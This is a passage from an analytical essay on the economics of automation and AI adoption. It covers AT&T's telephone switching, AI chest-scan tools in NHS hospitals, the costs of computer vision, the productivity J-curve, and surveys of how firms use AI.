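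After that, each exchange followed a routine that took two or three years. Engineers installed the equipment, sometimes in a new building. Meanwhile, the exchange gave out telephones and directories, hired temporary operators for jobs that would soon disappear, and had to find new ways to handle emergency calls and enquiries. Machinery replaced wages as the main cost of connecting calls, and AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices to match. Finally, workers moved the wires from the old equipment to the new.

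### The integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross use switching as their main example of an *integral task*, which they also model. In the model, a firm has n activities, such as billing or answering enquiries, and each activity needs its own task and the integral task. An activity costs 1, minus α/2 for each of its two tasks that a machine does, minus β if people do both or machines do both. So α measures the saving from using machines, and β measures the extra cost of combining a machine with a person. The model adds up the costs of the activities and multiplies the sum by n, because a firm with more activities is harder to run. Automating any one task costs θ.

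Take four activities, with α at 0.3, β at 0.2 and θ at 10. (The numbers are invented.) An activity then costs 0.8 if people do everything, 0.85 if a machine does only the switching, and 0.5 if machines do it all. If customers buy M − P units at a price of P, where M is the size of the market, and the firm sets the most profitable price, the results are:

| | No automation | Switching only | Everything |
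|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each unit | 12.8 | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| Cost of the machines | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Profit in a small market (M = 20) | 13 | 0.2 | −14 |
| Profit in a large market (M = 40) | 185 | 164 | 206 |

Automating only the switching loses money in both markets, and would even if the machine were free. This happens whenever β exceeds α/2. If β were 0.05 instead, the switch alone would pay for itself in the large market, because one machine would cut the cost of all four activities. An integral task is therefore both tempting and difficult to automate.

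The model was designed to fit AT&T's history, so the fit is not independent evidence. Nobody has measured β. But the model shows, as the one of the retailer's two managers did, that covering one step can be worth nothing or do harm. Like the O-ring and weak-link models, it gives no reason to put everything in a single system, because the five machines could be separate.

### Why small towns waited

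In the table, the small market keeps its operators because it has too few customers to pay for the machines. Feigenbaum and Gross think it mattered even more that possible connections grow roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, as links between pairs of tools grow with the number of tools. A town with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million possible connections, and one with 20,000 has about 200 million. If the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to possible connections, a machine saves a hundred times as much in the larger town.

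That probably overstates the effect, because people don't call everyone they could. Industry census figures reproduced by Feigenbaum and Gross work out at about 2,100 calls per telephone in 1902 and 1,700 in 1937, so calls grew no faster than telephones. A larger network did make each call harder to connect, because operators had more exchange names to learn and more switchboards to reach. But the industry employed 12.7 people per million calls in 1907 and 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T installed its first dial telephone, so the national figures show little sign of runaway costs. Costs may still have been a problem in the biggest cities, which were the ones AT&T worried about.

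Larger cities generally converted to dial service earlier. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of the next 400 and 7% of the rest. Many Americans still lived outside cities, which helps explain why the last conversions came so late. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed the work.

Automatic switching could still work in small exchanges, though. In the 1890s, some independent companies installed Strowger's switches in rural areas, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. Installation may have been easier for these companies because they started with fewer customers and less of an existing system to rebuild.

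Regulation doesn't seem to explain the delay. AT&T was a regulated monopoly that could use the cost of new equipment to justify higher rates, so if anything the rules encouraged it to buy switches. The change was also slow in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephone service. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

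### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross studied how exchanges reorganised by matching newspaper reports of conversions to census records of telephone workers from 1910 to 1940. They compared cities before and after conversion with cities that hadn't converted, allowing for population and state trends. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by about 36%. (They write "nearly 50%", but their estimate is in logarithms, which converts to a smaller percentage.) The number of electrical engineers rose by about 14%, clerks by 10% and managers by 9%, all from small numbers, while the number of electricians fell by 10%.

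AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators for local calls in big cities. That estimate isn't strictly comparable with the actual reduction, but part of the gap arose because operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which the switch couldn't. Those who remained were on average about a year and a half older, presumably because these calls needed more experience.

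Feigenbaum and Gross found in a companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, that conversion didn't reduce the overall employment of later generations of young women, who found clerical and service jobs instead. But the operators working at the time of conversion were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

### Chest scans in English hospitals

AT&T waited decades for a switch that worked well enough, but English hospitals already had several approved AI tools to choose from when NHS England, which runs the country's health service, launched a £21 million programme for chest scans in July 2023. The programme covered 66 of the 124 acute Trusts, which run general hospitals, in 12 regional imaging networks. The tools mark suspicious areas on an X-ray or CT scan or move urgent scans up the queue. Suppliers had to meet national requirements,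 including those of the medicines regulator, before they could bid.

Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the rollout from March to September 2024. The team, led from University College London, studied ten of the networks, three of them in depth. They interviewed 51 managers, clinicians, technical staff and suppliers, sat in on 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

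NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and to start using the tools in December. The three networks studied in depth signed in March, May and September 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 Trusts were using a tool with patients, and by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 were.

Choosing a tool took longer than expected. Each network received between four and nine bids, with so much technical paperwork that panel members worried about missing something. Some also doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers then questioned the decisions and in some cases brought legal challenges. The networks also could not sign contracts for their members, so in some networks every Trust had to complete its own.

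The next delay came from joining the tools to the hospitals' software. Trusts store scans and manage radiologists' work lists in systems from different suppliers, so engineers often had to repeat the integration in each Trust. One network had already standardised its systems, so it could do the integration once. Another used the programme as a chance to standardise, which delayed this deployment but should help with later tools.

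Each Trust also had its own forms and committees for safety and data-protection approval. Many wouldn't or couldn't accept a form written for another Trust, and some committees met rarely. Ramsay and colleagues found that a dedicated project manager made a big difference. Without one, clinicians often did the work on top of their normal jobs, during a busy winter.

Once a tool was running, the radiologist had to finish her own assessment before looking at the AI's, and hers took precedence. This keeps the AI from swaying her judgment, but it adds a task to every scan. If she takes three minutes to read an X-ray and 20 seconds to check the AI's result, her reading time goes up by 11%. The benefit therefore has to come from finding cancers she would have missed or seeing urgent patients sooner. Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues couldn't measure either. *Implementation, Experiences,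 Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out a plan for the next phase, which covers the tools' impact and cost and the experiences of patients and staff.

### Radiologists are still busy

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the radiology staff of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses a lot of AI, had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated from its 2024 census that the UK had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed.

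AI may have saved some work despite these numbers, because doctors order more scans than they used to. Reading images is also only part of the job. Radiologists timed in a Vancouver study, reported in 2013, spent about 36% of their time on it. A tool that halved reading time would therefore free about 18% of a radiologist's day, which a hospital with a backlog would probably use to read more scans.

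AI can cut the reading itself by much more when the rules allow it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening X-ray. In a trial of about 106,000 women, led by Kristina Lång, AI scored the images in one group, and those with a low score went to one radiologist instead of two. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. Most of the saving from this narrow tool came from the new rule on how many radiologists had to read each X-ray.

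In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them share it.

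### The price of a camera in a bakery

English hospitals had public money for their tools, but most firms have to decide whether a tool will pay for itself, and for a small firm it often won't. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated when computer vision would. It describes a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. The engineering for a complete system would cost $1,765,000 up front, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance.

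Their method spreads these costs over five years and adds the employer's other costs to wages. The engineering then comes to about $2.9 million and one baker's checking time to about $19,000. A firm would need roughly 150 bakers to break even, before paying for data or computing.

Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms would gain from automating only 23% of vision tasks, measured by the wages paid for them. They took the engineering cost from a single project that didn't involve images, but cutting that cost to a fifth would raise the share to no more than 33%. They also tried a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computing and a small team, which cost $165,000 plus $122,840 a year. That raised the share to 49%, and it would lower the bakery's break-even point to about 38 bakers.

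Since then, general AI models that understand photographs have made the bare-bones version more realistic, because a firm may not need to train a model. It would still need the small team for what Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, a commentary on the same findings, calls the "last mile", the customisation needed before a general technology fits a firm's business.

Firms can also reduce the cost by sharing it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. If every firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, and most of that is partial automation. (The cost model is different, so the drop from 23% doesn't mean that vision has become less attractive.) If one system serves a whole industry group, the share rises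 to 97%.

The English rollout suggests that 97% is far too optimistic for the near future. Sixteen suppliers bid in the ten networks, which chose only two of them, so the hospitals were already sharing development costs. They still had to handle integration, contracts and approvals locally. If a tool costs $1,765,000 to develop and 66 Trusts share that cost, each pays about $27,000. If each Trust also spends $100,000 on local work, that work makes up nearly 80% of its bill. Svanberg and colleagues had expected something like this, and warned that the effort of selling and coordinating shared systems would slow their adoption.

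### What a planner could have avoided

AT&T's costs came mostly from joining the switch to the rest of the business. If in 1910 it had owned a machine that could understand "Main 1234, please", write the billing ticket and calm a confused caller, it could have replaced its operators one at a time, and customers could have kept their telephones, numbers and habits. In the model, β would have been close to zero.

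The imaginary machine operator is good support for the premise that an agent can avoid the cost of joining tools, because a system as flexible as the person it replaces can take her place without much rebuilding. But the machine needs to understand speech and cope with interruptions far more than it needs to plan, since each call follows much the same course. It might also have left AT&T with a worse telephone system. Dialling let customers do part of the operator's work unpaid, and AT&T would have had little reason to consider dialling if a machine had taken the operator's seat.

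In the English hospitals, a planner could have done some of the paperwork that caused delays. It might have rewritten one safety assessment to fit each Trust's form, compared the bids with the specification, and drafted the code that linked the tool to each scan archive. But the network that had already standardised its software avoided much of the repeated work without using AI, and a single national form might have avoided much of the repeated work on approvals.

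A planner couldn't have signed the contracts, settled the suppliers' complaints or decided who would be responsible for a missed cancer. It would also have needed its own approval. The safety committees were considering a tool that marks scans or moves urgent ones up the queue, while people make every decision. They would have had to consider many more ways for things to go wrong with a system that could also book a follow-up scan and write to the patient.

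If one more general system checked the bakery's ingredients, counted the stock and kept the hygiene records, and these tasks took up 30% of the bakers' time, it would save $72,000 a year instead of $14,000. With five bakers, that would still not cover the cost of even the bare-bones version, but the break-even point would drop from about 38 bakers to about eight. The improvement comes from using one installation for several jobs, so three narrow tools that shared a model and a camera would do nearly as well, with the baker still deciding what to do about the flour.

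## Surveys and statistics on firms

AT&T and the English hospitals had to do a lot of work before automation helped them. If most firms have to do the same with AI, measured productivity should stall or dip while they prepare and rise later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) named this pattern after its shape on a chart.

### The productivity J-curve

These statistics measure total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and equipment don't explain. A firm that adopts a new technology also has to redesign its processes, train its staff and patch its software. The statistics count the hours spent on this work but mostly leave out the asset it produces, such as a better way of handling claims, so measured productivity falls at first. Later the asset helps the firm produce more, and measured productivity rises too fast because the statistics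 don't count the asset as an input.

Suppose Dana's insurer has 100 handlers who each settle 1,000 claims a year. For one year, 20 of them redesign the process and train the others instead of settling claims. The next year, all 100 settle 1,100 claims each. The last row of the table treats the redesign as an asset worth the 20,000 claims that the 20 handlers could have settled, and assumes that it has to earn 20% a year, or 4,000 claims.

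| | Before | Year of the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 100,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 |
| Measured output per handler | 1,000 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Output per handler, counting the redesign | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then jumps by 37.5%. With the redesign counted, it stays level and then rises by 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the size of these hidden assets. If investors pay more for a firm than its recorded assets would cost to replace, and the gap grows with the firm's spending on computers, they treat the excess as the value of the training and redesign that went with the computers. In the version published in 2021, they estimate that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, after counting the assets that go with computer hardware and software. In a revised abstract of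 the working paper, they call the effects for AI "small but growing". Investors may also pay more for a firm that has few competitors, so the method could overstate the hidden assets.

The early part of the curve is hard to test because a technology that will pay off in five years can produce the same disappointing figures today as one that never will. Researchers have to follow the same firms for long enough to see whether they recover.

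### A test in American factories

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to study AI in manufacturing. One of their two datasets is a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021. The other follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The AI was older than today's chatbots and was mostly narrow tools, such as cameras that find defects and software that predicts machine failures. About 23% of plants used AI.

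The researchers scored each plant or firm on how much AI it used and estimated the effect of a score one standard deviation higher, a standard way of expressing a sizeable difference between plants. They did this in three ways:

| Comparison | Period | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plants similar in size, age, equipment, management and other technology | 2021 | −1.3% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having expertise | 2021 | −44% |
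| The same firms before and after adoption | 2012–2017 | about −2% |

The 44% is an indirect estimate. About 12% of plant managers said a lack of AI expertise was a barrier to using AI. The other 88% of plants used slightly more AI (0.083 of a standard deviation) and produced about 6% less per worker. If the difference in AI use caused that whole gap, using a full standard deviation more AI would cause a gap about 12 times as large in logarithms, or a 54% loss of output per worker. Allowing for equipment reduces the estimated loss to 44%.

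Multiplying by 12 also magnifies any error. If half of the gap had some other cause, the 54% would drop to about 32%. For example, managers who named expertise may have looked into AI more seriously than those who named its cost, and they may run better plants. McElheran and colleagues partly address this. Among workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single plant, the managers' answer didn't predict AI use, and it didn't clearly predict productivity either. The researchers also say the 44% applies only to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The two smaller figures are probably a better guide to a typical user. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* gives a loss of 60 percentage points, which comes from an April draft by McElheran and colleagues that seems to have left the estimate in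 logarithms.

Uncounted work explains the insurer's dip in the example, but it does not fully explain these losses. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods waiting, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most, and many dropped routines that had worked well, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to dropping such routines. Among whole firms, the estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that those younger than about 13 years gained from AI straight away.

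The later gains are small. Firms that used more AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster between those years, by 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in revenue per worker for each standard deviation of AI use. The earlier loss was about 2%, so the data show an upturn but not that the average firm recovered that loss. McElheran and colleagues say that they can't locate the point where the returns become positive, and that the gains may be overstated because better firms were more likely to adopt AI.

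This is some of the best evidence that fitting narrow tools into a business is expensive, but it doesn't show whether a planner would have cost less. An agent that took over the maintenance schedule might have displaced the same shop-floor reviews.

### How many firms use AI

Newer surveys cover the AI that firms use now. The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now covers any business function, so a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts, and the older figures aren't comparable with the new ones.

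On the broader question, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that about 18% of firms used AI in the months after the change. By July 2026 the figure was 21.7%, according to an analysis by the office-space company WeWork in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

Only about 10% of businesses responded during the period that Bonney and colleagues studied. If AI users were twice as likely to respond as other firms, and the Bureau didn't correct for it, a reported AI use rate of 18% would mean that about 10% of firms used AI. The rise since then is more reliable than the level, as long as the bias stays about the same.

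Most of these firms use AI for a few separate steps. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help people with existing tasks. The most common use of generative AI is writing or editing.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey say their organizations regularly use AI. *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) survey in which 69% of firms used AI. Much of the difference comes from who is counted. The Census figure gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Weighted by employment, it was 32% instead of 18%. More than a third of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work for organizations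 with revenue above $1 billion.

McKinsey's survey is more useful for agents, which the Census question doesn't separate from other AI. Among large organizations, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function in mid-2026, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller ones, the figure stayed at 22%. About 600 respondents came from large organizations, which gives a margin of error of roughly four points, so the rise is probably real among the kinds of firm that answer McKinsey. The rise at large organizations would also make sense if connecting an agent to a company's systems costs about the same however much work the agent does, because a large firm can spread that cost over more work.

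Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to Carlsmith's agentic planner. But respondents decide for themselves what fits this definition, and some may count a script that calls a language model because the supplier sold it as an agent. Scaling agents in one function may also involve only a small part of a company. Even in IT, where scaling was most common, about 12% of all respondents reported it.

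### Obstacles that firms report

Surveys could test the premise that joining tools is costly by asking firms directly, but the best official data don't separate out integration. In the 2021 survey of American plants, managers chose among these barriers to AI:

| Barrier | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| No suitable use | 28% |
| Lack of expertise | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% |
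| Uncertainty about regulation | 1% |

Integration could be part of the first two answers. A manager quoted $50,000 for a camera system, including $40,000 to connect it to the production line, would presumably tick "cost". Another, whose machines didn't work with the tools on sale, might say AI had no suitable use in her plant. So the 43% isn't evidence for or against the premise.

A follow-up by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), provides some indirect evidence. It found that AI use was correlated with cloud computing but not with older on-site computers. Cloud systems may be easier to connect to AI, but the plants that buy them may also be keener on new technology in general.

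Surveys that name integration as an obstacle tend to come from companies that sell products to fix it, like the OutSystems poll of insurers' IT leaders. Surveys of workers have less of this problem, but they ask about a person's own habits rather than a company's systems. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026 and found that they were more likely to use AI when it fitted their existing workflows and their managers supported it. Nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security, according to Gallup data reported by Rachyl Jones (2026) in *Why your employees aren't using AI*. An agent with access to more of the company's data might make those workers more reluctant.

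AI may also be making integration cheaper. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A firm that can write its own software can presumably also write some of the connections between its tools, as Drexler expected. But about 20% said that running costs, such as per-token charges, had limited their use of AI. These charges would be higher for an agent that takes many turns than for a script.

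### Why earnings haven't moved

More firms are scaling AI, but the share of McKinsey's respondents who attribute any of their organization's earnings before interest and tax to it has not risen. It was 39% in the previous edition of the survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) and 37% in 2026, a difference within the margin of error. In the NBER survey that Tsipursky cites, nearly nine in ten executives saw little measurable effect on productivity or employment.

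People who use AI themselves are more positive. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said it had made them more productive. They may be mistaken, since the developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But workers could be more productive without their firms earning much more. The extra code that developers wrote with AI mostly didn't lead to more releases, and writing reports faster won't raise earnings much at a firm held back by some other task.

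Competition could also keep earnings flat even if AI brings large benefits. If AI saves Dana's insurer and its rivals $20 each per claim, they may all cut their premiums until customers receive the whole saving. The insurer's managers could then truthfully report no effect on earnings. The 37% also includes firms with any positive effect, however small, so it doesn't change when a firm's gain grows from 1% of earnings to 4%.

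Some firms may also be early in the J-curve. If so, the share with higher earnings should start to rise as the firms that adopted first finish reorganising. Firms' forecasts are not much help in judging when this will happen. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Firms are better at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

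McKinsey recommends redesigning workflows and sells advice on how to do it. It calls 6% of its survey respondents "high performers" because they attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them say their organizations have fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. But there were only 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 68 high performers and 357 others reported a redesign. Roughly five in six of the respondents who reported one were therefore not high performers. Firms that were already doing well may also have had more money and time for a redesign.

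High performers were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents other than coding agents (40% against 15%). They were also ahead on specialised AI tools (44% against 24%) and chatbots (77% against 45%). Firms that make money from AI seem to use more of every kind, so their greater use of agents may not be evidence for agents in particular.
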